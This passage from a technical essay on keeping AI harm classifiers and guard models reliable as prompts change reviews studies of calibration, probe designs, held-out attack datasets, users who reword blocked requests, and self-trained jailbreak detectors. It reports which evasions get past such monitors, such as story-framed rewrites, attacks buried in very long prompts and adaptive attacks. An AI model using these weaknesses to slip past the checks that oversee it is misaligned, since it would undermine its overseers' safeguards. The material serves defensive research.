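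Deferral worked well for Surana's average-loss model. The error rate on the comments it still decided fell from 5.35% without deferral to 2.41% when it deferred 10% of comments and 0.75% when it deferred 30%. Deferral helped the reweighted model less. Under group DRO, the error rate rose as the model deferred more, so reviewers were receiving comments that the model would mostly have judged correctly. On comments mentioning white people, every method got at least 14% of the remaining decisions wrong, however many comments the model deferred.

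Surana attributes the group DRO failure to a lasting mismatch between the model's confidence and its correctness, but a simple upward shift in scores could produce a similar failure. If training multiplied all the odds of toxicity by nine, a comment with a 10% chance of being toxic would score 0.5 and go to a reviewer, although calling it benign would be right nine times in ten. A comment with a 50% chance would score 0.9, so the model would label it toxic without review and be wrong half the time.

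In an earlier experiment, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found the opposite for group DRO. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* tested deferral on five datasets, including CivilComments with BERT. With average-loss training, deferral raised average accuracy but helped the worst group much less, and on celebrity photographs it lowered that group's accuracy. With group DRO, deferral improved both average and worst-group accuracy. They defined their CivilComments groups using only whether a comment mentions Christianity, which makes the task simpler than Surana's.

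Jones and colleagues also show theoretically that deferring more cases raises accuracy on a group if the classifier starts above 50% on that group and lowers it if the classifier starts below. This holds when the group's confidence is distributed symmetrically and meets a mild condition on its shape. Group DRO can help by raising accuracy on the worst group above 50%. Surana's result is therefore a reason to test deferral after worst-case training, but it doesn't show that the two never work together.

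### Would recalibration on fresh data repair either method?

Whether recalibration can repair the scores depends partly on the method. Temperature scaling divides every log-odds by one number, T, which makes scores less extreme if T is above 1. Surana tried it on all three models, and the best T was 1.0 each time, which leaves the scores unchanged. This is little evidence about whether the scores can be repaired, because temperature scaling keeps every score on the same side of 0.5 and preserves the order of confidence. It therefore can't undo an upward shift or change which comments the model defers first. Platt scaling, which also adds an intercept, could do both, but Surana did not try adding one. Alexandari and colleagues found that temperature scaling alone left the average predictions out of line with the true class shares, and that adding intercepts largely fixed this.

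A single intercept would still not fix reweighted scores whose errors differ across identity groups. Multicalibration methods aim to make scores accurate within each group as well as overall. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) applies one to a DistilBERT model on CivilComments, using eight identity groups, but starts from a standard baseline rather than a reweighted model. Even perfect recalibration for all prompts together would leave the ranking unchanged, so benign comments that scored 0.99 would get lower scores but still rank above toxic comments that had scored 0.9.

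Poor calibration is common without either method. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine language-model guards on 12 benchmarks. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on replies, and most of the guards were overconfident. On prompts disguised to get past safeguards, one guard had a calibration error of 34.9% despite an F1 score of 92.8% (F1 combines precision and the share of harm caught). Surana's 13.4% for group DRO is no worse than many of these figures, though the models and data differ too much for a direct comparison.

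Liu and colleagues also measured how much fresh labels help. They fitted a temperature for three versions of Llama Guard on either an unrelated benchmark or 100 examples from the same source as the test prompts.

| Guard | Original error | Unrelated benchmark | 100 matching examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 26.8% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |

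Matching data clearly helped, but scaling the scores by a single temperature still left most of the error. Recalibrating without labels was riskier. One method adjusts the scores using their average over a batch of new prompts, which fails if the batch has an unusual share of harmful ones. On a benchmark containing only harmful prompts, it raised Llama Guard 3's error from 7.6% to 24.9%.

Newer guards are still miscalibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3Guard ranked prompts and replies slightly better than the paper's own guard, but its calibration error was higher (0.138 against 0.0875). The paper's guard compares how well a text fits the labels "safe" and "unsafe", and computes its probabilities as if both were equally common. Those probabilities would therefore need the log-odds correction on live traffic, and Lek and colleagues note that the true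 share of unsafe text, which is needed to tune a threshold, is often unknown.

Changes in wording and format add errors to a guard's scores that a single correction can't remove. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that guards scored paraphrases of the same content differently, especially in smaller models, and that training for consistent scores also improved calibration. In *UniGuard* (2026), Pham, Vu and colleagues trained a guard on several versions of each case, such as a prompt, a conversation and a record of an AI agent's actions. They penalised the guard when its confidence on one version exceeded its average probability for the correct label on the others. On three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies, average calibration error was 30% without the penalty, 18% with temperature scaling and 8% with the penalty. With the penalty, the guard could decide 73% to 78% of cases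 without deferring them, up from 34% to 42%. Pham and colleagues fitted the temperature to data resembling the training set, so the comparison doesn't show how well temperature scaling would have worked if fitted to fresh data.

Recalibration can do little when almost all of a guard's scores are zero or one. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a single temperature parameter cut the calibration error of a guard that outputs only a label from 4.3% to 1.5%. A guard that writes out its reasoning first gave 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. It had so few scores in between that it kept only about a tenth of its recall when the false-positive rate had to be 1%.

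Getting enough fresh labels also takes a lot of work when harm is rare. An operator needs about 96 harmful prompts to estimate the harmful share to within about 20% of its value with 95% confidence. At a rate of 0.1%, that means labelling about 96,000 randomly chosen prompts. Correcting each group separately requires a similar number of harmful prompts from each group. Reviewing flagged prompts takes less work, since 1,000 flags from the earlier classifier would contain about 80 harmful prompts. Those labels can correct the scores above the threshold but not below it, where the 100 missed harmful prompts are spread among about 989,000 others.

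## Do changes in real prompts stay within what either method covers?

Both methods can prepare a classifier for a new mix of familiar kinds of prompts. Neither offers a guarantee for a new kind of prompt unless the uncertainty set extends beyond the training data, as a Wasserstein ball can.

Whether a prompt is of a new kind depends partly on the features the classifier uses. A request in an unfamiliar code is new to a classifier that looks for particular words, but a language model might represent the code much like the plain term, which would make the request similar to ones the classifier has seen. Researchers therefore train on some kinds of prompt, test on others and measure how far accuracy falls. This only approximates testing on future prompts, which would require timestamped prompts from many months.

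### From short prompts to long ones

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their training set had about 3,200 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short benign prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The test prompts included three kinds that were not in the training set: long prompts of up to about a million tokens (words or parts of words), attacks disguised with publicly known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

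The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which read the prompts and gave a verdict.

| Error | Kind in training? | Linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | Yes | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | Yes, 41 examples | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Long attacks missed | No | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
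| Known jailbreaks missed | No | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Story rewrites missed | No | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Long benign prompts flagged | No | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The linear probe averages its score over every token. A 100-token harmful request in a 900,000-token prompt contributes one part in 9,000 to the average, so the probe misses almost all such attacks. The attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but it still averages over the whole prompt. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further work takes a weighted average within every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so harmless text elsewhere cannot lower the score. However, taking a maximum creates more chances of a false alarm as prompts get longer. One design that relied on the highest-scoring single tokens flagged 82% of long benign prompts.

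Neither training method could have fixed the failure on long prompts, because no weighting of short prompts produces a long one. The new design works by assuming that a harmful request still looks harmful over a few words wherever it appears. Adding long prompts to the training data also worked, reducing the attention probe's misses to 1.3% of long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much.

Multi-turn attacks are a better fit for the two methods. They made up 1.3% of the training examples, close to the 2% of coded prompts in the invented example, and the selected probe missed a quarter of them. An operator could raise their weight or make them a group in group DRO. Kramár and colleagues instead minimised the average loss on a mix they had set by hand, after discarding many of their cyber and multi-turn examples. Restoring some of the multi-turn examples might be a better first step than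 giving a large weight to the 41 they kept.

Some new kinds of prompt were easy to classify. The selected probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than it did plain short attacks, perhaps because the disguises themselves look suspicious. Story rewrites, which resemble the fictional framing of group B, were much harder for every classifier in the table.

The study used worst-case reasoning only in its search for probe designs. Kramár and colleagues produced about 2,500 designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. They scored each design by its largest weighted error, so the search favored designs that reduced whichever error was worst, but they still trained the probes themselves on average loss. The best design had a combined test error of 2.5%, against 2.6% for the selected probe, which is too small a difference to be meaningful.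 The search had also used some long prompts for scoring, so long prompts were not entirely new for this design.

### Error weights as a guess about the target

Kramár and colleagues combined the error rates into one number, which they used to compare trained probes and set their thresholds. They gave false flags on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false flags on benign cybersecurity questions 2. Weights like these reflect both how common the operator expects each kind of prompt to be and how much each mistake matters. They amount to a guess about the target distribution, though Kramár and colleagues did not use them to reweight the training loss.

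The choice of weights changed the ranking. With the weights above, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest combined error, and the plain attention probe came ninth of 16 classifiers. In an earlier version, which gave missed attacks a weight of 1, Flash came eighth of 15 and the attention probe came third. An operator who relied on that earlier ranking could have deployed the attention probe, which missed 92% of long attacks.

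Choosing validation data also requires a guess about how prompts will change. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the probe with the lowest validation error, but the validation data contained no long prompts, multi-turn conversations or jailbreaks. For many designs, another of the 100 probes did much better on the test data. They suggest that a better mix of validation data might have helped them choose a probe that performed closer to that one.

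### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade, in which a probe passes its uncertain cases to a language model, can handle some unfamiliar prompts without new training data. The cascade built for Gemini had a lower combined error than either the selected probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, though the error bars were wide.

The cascade helps with a new kind of prompt only if the probe's score is uncertain enough to send the prompt to the language model. A linear probe gives a long attack nearly the same score as the benign text around it, so it would probably clear the prompt without the language model being run. The language model can also miss attacks, as Flash did with a fifth of the story rewrites. If unfamiliar prompts become common and the probe's scores for them are uncertain, more prompts will go to the language model and the cascade will cost more to run. Kramár and colleagues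 also state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which an attacker adjusts a prompt in response to the defence.

A second model can also check a guard's verdicts. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three open guards on 13 public datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, hidden instructions and benign text. On average, the guards flagged 6% to 10% of benign inputs and missed 46% to 59% of harmful ones. Differences in policy may explain some of the misses, because a guard built to find harmful content may not count an instruction hidden in an email as harmful.

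GPT-5.4 was then given ten labelled examples from other datasets and asked to predict which of the guard's verdicts were right on a dataset it had no examples from.

| Guard | Guard's accuracy | Accuracy of the best GPT-5.4 checker |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% |

Calling a yes-or-no verdict wrong amounts to giving the opposite verdict, so GPT-5.4 was in effect a second, better classifier. Smaller models that the researchers fine-tuned for the same job gained at most 15 points, and some did worse than always trusting the guard. The checkers' scores can also be used to choose which verdicts to set aside. Even the best system had to set aside about half to five-eighths of the verdicts, depending on the guard, to get the error rate among the rest down to 15%. Faulkner and colleagues did not try worst-case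 training or training reweighted to a guessed target.

### Holding out whole datasets

Reweighting does appear in a study of prompt-attack classifiers, *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), which trained linear probes on 18 datasets containing about 105,000 inputs. In ordinary cross-validation, which tests a probe on unseen examples from the same datasets it trained on, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin left out each dataset in turn and tested on it, AUC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the drop ranged from about 0.08 to 0.17.

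For six datasets, Fomin could compare accuracy with and without examples from the same source in training.

| Test dataset | Contents | Source in training | Source held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Half jailbreaks and similar attacks | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | Two-fifths jailbreaks and role-play | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Benign emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
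| Deepset | About a third attacks | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | About a third attacks | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Most of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so anything that identifies a dataset also predicts the label. For example, without Enron, most of the emails left in the training data contain attacks, which is probably why the probe flagged 17% of Enron's benign emails. Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts explain the whole drop. Removing 14 features that depended on particular datasets lowered AUC by only 0.1 points.

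Reweighting lowered accuracy on held-out data. Weighting each dataset in inverse proportion to its size lowered it by 1.0 point, a gentler version by 0.5, and balancing the categories of attack by 0.8. All three aimed for a balanced mix, so an operator who knew which old prompts the new ones would resemble might do better by giving those more weight. Fomin discusses group DRO but did not run it. With datasets as groups, it would have emphasised whichever training dataset the probe handled worst, perhaps Deepset, which would help with the held-out dataset only if the two were similar.

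Another test held out all the datasets in a category at once. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct harmful requests. The probe caught 71% of these requests when only one of the two datasets was held out, but 45% when both were. For jailbreaks and hidden instructions, also removing the related datasets lowered the detection rate by a percentage point or less. Datasets can thus share a name such as "jailbreak" even when training on one barely helps a classifier detect prompts from another, and an operator who groups prompts by such names may overestimate what the training data cover.

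The size of the drop is hard to generalize to a chat service. About a tenth of the inputs were exact duplicates shared between benign datasets, so some of the held-out benign data were not new, which makes the test too easy. But the datasets probably differ in what they count as malicious, which would make the drop larger than new wording alone would.

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) changed what the probe reads by adding a short instruction after the user's message. The instruction asks the language model to classify the message as malicious or benign, and the probe reads the activations at the end of the instruction. The service then discards the instruction, so it doesn't affect the reply. They tested this on 13 datasets, holding out each in turn. The table averages over the nine that contain malicious prompts.

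| Language model | AUC without instruction | AUC with instruction | Caught at 1% false positives, without | Caught at 1% false positives, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.897 | 0.936 | 31% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.942 | 0.947 | 30% | 35% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.917 | 0.949 | 18% | 42% |

On Llama and Gemma, an instruction that called the classes A and B without explaining them raised AUC about as much as one that named them. Naming the classes helped more at the strict threshold. Even then, the probes missed about half to two-thirds of malicious prompts, and the one on Qwen caught only 0.5% of Mosscap's password requests.

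Results on Gemma suggest that changing the representation can make new prompts more closely resemble old ones. David and Fomin measured the average difference between the activations for malicious and benign prompts in all but one source, then used it to rank prompts from the remaining source. AUC was 0.74 for the prompts alone and about 0.93 with an added request to classify them. Off-topic text raised AUC by about as much, so the request itself was not the cause. They tried neither worst-case nor reweighted training. Weights on old attacks might be more useful if new attacks come to resemble them in the activations, but that is untested.

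The largest fall was in a competition where classifiers read a query and an AI model's written reasoning and judged whether the reasoning was safe. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes an entry in which XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder, had a macro F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) of 0.834 in validation and 0.448 in the test. Flipping a coin would score at least as well unless one label applied to less than about a fifth of the test cases.

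The training examples were 8,000 to 12,000 characters long and in one language, while the test examples averaged 424 characters and covered more than 15 languages. A simpler classifier based on word frequencies fell from 0.793 in validation to 0.500 on the test, so the model with the better validation score did worse on the test. The final entry scored 0.660 by combining several judgements from language models with a search for refusals in 22 languages.

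Condrey attributes such failures to features that are informative in the training data but absent from the test data. In a companion task on detecting AI-written solutions, a "final answer" marker appeared in 94% of training examples and in no test examples, which is support mismatch in a single feature. Yet features present in every text also transferred poorly. Adding seven measures of vocabulary raised the validation score by 0.172 but the test score by only 0.009. Condrey did not run the same analysis on XLM-RoBERTa, so the explanation for its drop is plausible but unproven. The entry used neither reweighting to a guessed target nor worst-case training, and a simultaneous change in length and language is more drastic than most services would see in a month.

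### Adding data from the deployed service

Alfano and colleagues show how much an operator can gain from examples of the target. Their training data for the Beam probe came from an automated attack campaign, deployment and two outside vendors. They trained one probe on about 325,000 labelled passages from the campaign alone and another on about 316,000 from all the sources. They scored each probe on how well it ranked passages at false-positive rates below 10%, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

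| Test data | Trained on campaign only | Trained on all sources |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 0.937 | 0.930 |
| Deployment and vendors | 0.698 | 0.836 |

The two training sets were almost the same size, so the improvement came from the source of the examples. Changes within the campaign mattered much less. On adversarially worded requests, a probe trained on direct requests scored 0.910, compared with 0.917 for one trained on adversarial wording. Moving from simulated software tools to real ones lowered the score by about 0.012. New wording made little difference when the same automated system produced the old and new requests, but real users may reword requests in ways that the system does not.

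Even when the training data includes every source, a change in the mix of sources would change the probe's overall false-positive rate. At the thresholds that flagged 5% of benign validation conversations overall, the probe flagged 2.5% of benign test conversations from the campaign, 6.9% from deployment, 9.6% from one vendor and 19.3% from the other, though the last figure is very uncertain.

Both methods address this problem, because the operator could reweight the sources to match an expected mix or treat them as groups in group DRO. Alfano and colleagues tried neither. They weighted harmful and benign passages equally, and did the same for requests and replies, but this weighting wasn't based on a forecast of the mix.

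The probe had mixed results on outside data. It caught 79% of harmful single requests from another benchmark, compared with 95% of harmful requests in its own test data, but it wrongly flagged only 0.6% of 3,217 benign coding sessions.

### Training on paraphrases

An operator without examples of future wording can generate some. *Guarding the Meaning* does this for chatbot replies. One guard gave a plain refusal a safety score of 0.98 and a reworded refusal 0.41, although both were harmless. The training procedure needs no harm labels:

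1. A language model writes several paraphrases of a reply.
2. The same model, acting as a judge, removes any that change the meaning.
3. The guard scores the remaining versions, and a rule turns their scores into one target.
4. Training moves the guard's score for each version towards that target.

The rule in the third step leans towards caution. The target is the 25th percentile if most versions score low for safety and a few score much higher. Scores of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.95 give a target of 0.25, while their mean is 0.50. The target is the 75th percentile if a few versions score much lower than the rest, and the 40th if the scores are roughly symmetric. Using the mean instead made guards more consistent in most cases, but partly by pushing scores towards "safe", and it lowered their accuracy on a separate benchmark.

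With the cautious rule, the share of replies whose verdict changed under at least one paraphrase fell for all six guards tested. It fell from 45% to 25% for the larger Llama Guard and from 28% to 9% for the larger Granite Guardian. Those figures average over three bands of the original score and overstate how common these changes were. Even before training, the verdict changed for fewer than 1% of the replies that the guards first scored as confidently safe. Accuracy on the separate benchmark rose by 1.2 to 3.3 points for five guards and fell by 0.1 points for the sixth.

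The paper also tests styles absent from training, such as legal language and pirate talk, and concludes that the gains carry over. The results for the two larger guards are less clear. After training, their verdicts changed less often on replies first scored as confidently unsafe, but more often on those first scored as confidently safe, where the rate rose from 6.5% to 10.0% for Llama Guard and from 18.9% to 26.9% for Granite Guardian.

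Paraphrase training resembles training over a Wasserstein ball, except that it adds readable sentences instead of nudged embeddings. Group DRO helped inspire the cautious rule, but the researchers ran neither group DRO nor reweighting to a guessed target, and they paraphrased replies instead of prompts. Coverage also depends on the model that writes the paraphrases, which can't include a stand-in term that users haven't invented yet.

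## What if users react to the classifier, and does retraining help?

In every example so far, next month's prompts were the same whichever classifier the operator deployed. But real users may react to the classifier. If it blocks a harmful request, the user may reword it, and if it keeps flagging a user's harmless prompts, that user may leave the service. The target distribution then depends on the classifier, so the operator cannot settle on a target before training.

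### A target that moves with the classifier

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions performative when acting on them changes the data they are about. They write D(θ) for the distribution that results from deploying a classifier with parameters θ, and define the classifier's performative risk as its loss on that distribution:

PR(θ) = E_{D(θ)}[ℓ(θ; x, y)].

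Changing θ changes both the loss on each prompt and the prompts users send. Reweighted training uses one fixed target and worst-case training uses one fixed uncertainty set, so neither accounts for the change in prompts. To account for it, the operator would need a separate guess at the target, or a separate uncertainty set, for every classifier under consideration.

A common response is to keep retraining on the latest data:

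θ_{t+1} = argmin_θ E_{D(θ_t)}[ℓ(θ; x, y)].

If this process settles, it reaches a stable point, a classifier that is the best available for the prompts it brings about. A stable point can still be worse than the performative optimum, the classifier with the lowest performative risk.

Suppose harmful users can choose between two phrasings, A and B, and the operator can choose among three classifiers with the same false-positive rate. The first detects 90% of harmful prompts in A and 50% in B, the second detects 70% in both, and the third detects 50% in A and 90% in B. If all harmful users start with A, training on last week's prompts gives the first classifier. If they then switch to B, it catches 50%. Retraining gives the third classifier, the users switch back to A, and it also catches 50%. This repeats every week. Worst-case training over the two phrasings gives the second classifier, which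 catches 70% of harmful prompts whichever phrasing they use.

The result changes if only a share s of harmful users move to the less detected phrasing and the rest always keep the first. The 90/50 classifier then catches

90 · (1 − s) + 50 · s = 90 − 40s percent,

which is more than 70% as long as s is below one half.

| Share who move | 90/50, never retrained | Retrained weekly, on average | 70/70 |
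|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| 25% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| 75% | 60% | 55% | 70% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 70% |

When 75% of users switch phrasing in response to the classifier, retraining every week is worse than never retraining. The classifier that catches 90% of the first phrasing and 50% of the second receives mostly the second, so retraining replaces it with one that catches 50% of the first and 90% of the second. Everyone then uses the first phrasing, and the new classifier catches only half of those prompts.

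When users respond more gradually, a stable classifier may not be the best one. Suppose the operator can choose any classifier between the extremes, such as 80/60, and each point of difference between the two detection rates leads another 2.5% of harmful users to move. At 75/65, a quarter of them move and the classifier catches 72.5%, the best possible result. At 80/60, half of them move, creating an even mix on which every available classifier catches 70%. Retraining would gain nothing by changing 80/60, so that classifier is stable, but it does no better than the 70/70 classifier from worst-case training. Gaining the extra 2.5 points requires knowing how users respond.

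Full retraining would not even reach 80/60, because it jumps from one extreme to the other. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if small changes to the classifier have small enough effects on the data, and if the loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a minimum amount everywhere. If any one of these conditions is not met, retraining can fail to converge. In the example, the detection rate changes in a straight line between the extremes, so the loss is not strongly convex. The classifier would settle at 80/60 if it were adjusted by a small step each week, a variant they also analyse.

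Strong convexity also keeps stable points close to performative optima. In general, though, convergence doesn't guarantee a good classifier. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable points converge to the highest performative risk instead of the lowest. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same classifier always produces the same distribution, which leaves out slang that spreads for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

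Logs of past prompts can mislead the operator in a similar way. Suppose the 70/70 classifier runs for months and harmful users keep the first phrasing because they gain nothing by moving. On the logged prompts, 90/50 would have caught 20 percentage points more. But if the operator switches to it and harmful users all move to the second phrasing, it catches 20 points less than 70/70 did. Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, prove that a sequence of classifiers can have low regret on the prompts that actually arrived but high regret once the comparison includes how users would have reacted to the alternatives, or the reverse.

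### What rewording costs the user

The share of users who change their prompts in response to a classifier depends on what the change costs them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game in which one player, Jury, publishes a classifier, and the other, Contestant, sees it and may change an input, at a cost, to get it accepted. Jury's score depends on the true label of the original input. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant changes a rejected input only if getting it accepted costs less than 2.

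Their introductory example is a school that uses the number of books in a household to predict a pupil's success. Say the school wants pupils from households with more than 60 books, and each extra book costs 0.1. Families will buy books if they need fewer than 20 more to get in. If the school raises its cutoff to 80, it admits the pupils it wanted, but families with between 60 and 80 books must now buy some. A stricter harm classifier may similarly force benign users to reword harmless prompts to avoid a flag.

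Hardt and colleagues give an efficient, near-optimal learning method for costs that, like the price of books, are calculated by comparing a value for the new input with a value for the old one. For general costs, finding even an approximately optimal classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. They tested their approach on real spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using simulated spammer reactions and a rough model of what each change would cost a spammer. The approach outperformed a standard classifier even when the cost model was substantially wrong and spammers changed their reviews only a little.

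Some features are harder for users to give up than others. A spammer who removes the link from a message also removes its purpose. By the same reasoning, a harm classifier should hold up better if it relies on what a user is asking for rather than on particular words. Reweighted and worst-case training ignore these differences between features unless the operator builds them into the guess or the uncertainty set. Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping the classifier secret is not a reliable alternative, because information can leak and outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions.

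### Guarding against a wrong guess about reactions

An operator can guess how users will react and then allow for error in that guess. In *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, Xue and Sun (2024) start with a guessed distribution D(θ) for each classifier θ and put a KL ball of the same radius around each distribution. They then choose the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss over its own ball.

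In the example with three classifiers, suppose the operator guesses that 30% of harmful users will move. The 90/50 classifier would then catch 78%, and it is the best choice if the guess is right. As the radius of the KL ball grows, the ball includes mixes in which more users move. At a radius of about 0.09, it reaches an even mix, and 70/70 becomes the better choice. If the operator guesses that nobody will move, no radius helps, because a KL ball cannot include a phrasing that is absent from the guess.

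Xue and Sun tested the idea on credit scoring, using real applicants' records and simulated reactions. In one experiment, applicants could change three of nine features and reacted more or less strongly than guessed. As the range of possible errors widened, the robust method could improve more on the plain optimum in the worst case. In a second experiment, the plain optimum was better when the guess was exactly right, and the robust method had some advantage when the error was moderate or large. This is the same pattern as with a fixed target. The operator still has to choose the radius, and Xue and Sun suggest basing it on either a list of plausible reactions or a small sample from the actual target.

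Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, combine worst-case training with repeated retraining. In each round, the learner collects data produced by the current model and applies Wasserstein training to them. It penalises the squared distance that examples move instead of setting a fixed radius. Wang and colleagues prove that this converges to a stable point if there are limits on how sharply users respond and the loss is strongly convex. Neural harm classifiers don't have a strongly convex loss. *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (2024) criticises an earlier combination of the two ideas for unrealistic assumptions about smoothness and sensitivity. Wang and colleagues simulated credit scoring in their experiments, so neither they nor Xue and Sun provide direct evidence about text.

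### When users leave a service that fails them

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, study users who leave instead of changing their behaviour. In each round, a group k keeps a fraction ν(R_k) of its users, which falls as the group's loss R_k rises, and gains b_k new ones:

users next round = users now · ν(R_k) + b_k.

Suppose the fraction of a group's users who stay each week is one minus the group's error rate. The group then levels off at b_k, the number who join each week, divided by its error rate. If 100 plain-request users and 100 fiction writers join each week, with error rates of 5% and 20%, the service ends up with 2,000 plain-request users and 500 fiction writers. The training data are now 80% plain requests, although both groups joined at the same rate. Average-loss training on these data will favour plain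 requests further, and more fiction writers will leave.

Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups that started with equal sizes and similar accuracy. Under average-loss training, small random differences grew, and in most runs one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. Training on the worst case in a χ² ball kept accuracy at about 80%. The method needs no group labels, but the operator must choose a lower limit α for the smallest group's share. They set the radius to (1/α − 1)², which is 16 for a group of 20% and 2,401 for a group of 2%. A radius of 2,401 is far larger than necessary, since a radius of 49 already includes a mix containing only the 2% group.

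Hashimoto and colleagues also tested an autocomplete system trained on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. About 1,000 crowd workers retyped tweets with its help and answered whether they would keep using it. The researchers then used the answers to simulate how the two groups would grow. With χ² training, the share of African-American English users who stayed rose from 0.70 to 0.85, while the share for Standard American English fell slightly. The survey answers came from people, but nobody left a service, and predicting the next word is a different task from judging harm.

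This model fits benign users whose prompts a harm classifier keeps flagging. Harmful users probably react in the opposite way. When the classifier misses a harmful prompt, its loss is high, but the user has succeeded and has a reason to stay and write more prompts like it. If the operator labels those prompts correctly, they take up a growing share of the data, and even average-loss training will give them more weight. If the operator does not find them, the service loses benign users and keeps harmful ones. Hashimoto and colleagues also warn that, in worst-case training, a high-loss group created by an adversary can easily look like a neglected minority.

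### Retraining on the classifier's own labels

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test to a chat service's situation. It uses about 3,900 jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a chatbot's safety training, and 19,650 benign prompts, all from February to December 2023. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on the first month of data to detect jailbreaks missed 0.2% of them at first. Nine months later, without retraining, it missed 5.5%.

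They then tried self-training, which needs no human labels after the first month:

1. The current detector labels every prompt that arrives during the week.
2. Those labels join the training data as though they were correct.
3. A new detector trains on all the data so far and replaces the old one.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, self-training cut the share of attacks missed over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%. Weekly retraining on human labels for every prompt did no better. Piet and colleagues attribute this to slow drift. The detector still detected most new attacks when they appeared, so nearly all its labels were correct, and each retraining widened the range of attacks it could detect the following week.

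Self-training was less successful in other settings. The table gives the share of attacks caught at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Setting | No retraining | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial labels, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels, retraining every two months | 98.0% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
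| One month, weekly, smaller model | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| One month, weekly, training only a final classification layer | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

Retraining the detector on its own labels was worse than not retraining it in three of the five settings. Retraining on human labels worked in all five, so the problem was the detector's labels, not the retraining. Piet and colleagues ran most of these variants only once, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Retraining only on the half of the prompts that the detector was least sure about saved money but lowered the share caught from 99.8% to 97.8%.

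Self-training would also do badly if users reacted as in the two-phrasing example. Once all harmful users moved to a phrasing that the classifier detects half the time, it would label half their prompts benign, and retraining on those labels would teach it to miss such prompts. Piet and colleagues did not test this. They assumed that attackers either did not know about the detector or did not adapt to it, so their results cover only drift.

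Many of the attacks also reuse the same texts. About 3,000 of them are samples from 76 texts on a website where users voted for the jailbreaks that worked. Piet and colleagues used the votes to simulate which texts people would have used each day, and combined each text with a different harmful request. Each text appears about 40 times on average, so if a detector labelled a new text correctly in its first week, later samples of that text were easy to label. It would be harder to keep up with users who each wrote their own version.

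The self-trained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the attacks that produced harmful replies from two machine-generated types absent from the dataset. A second system, which checks whether a suspicious prompt reliably leads a chatbot to give harmful replies, caught 51% and 79%. It was less accurate than the self-trained detector on familiar attacks, and Piet and colleagues suggest using it to find new types of attack for analysts to examine.

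Because the benign prompts came from real users on known dates, this is better evidence about change over time than tests that hold out a dataset. But Piet and colleagues used neither worst-case training nor reweighting to a guessed future mix, so their results don't show whether either would have slowed the rise in misses without retraining.

### Updating with a few hundred fresh labels

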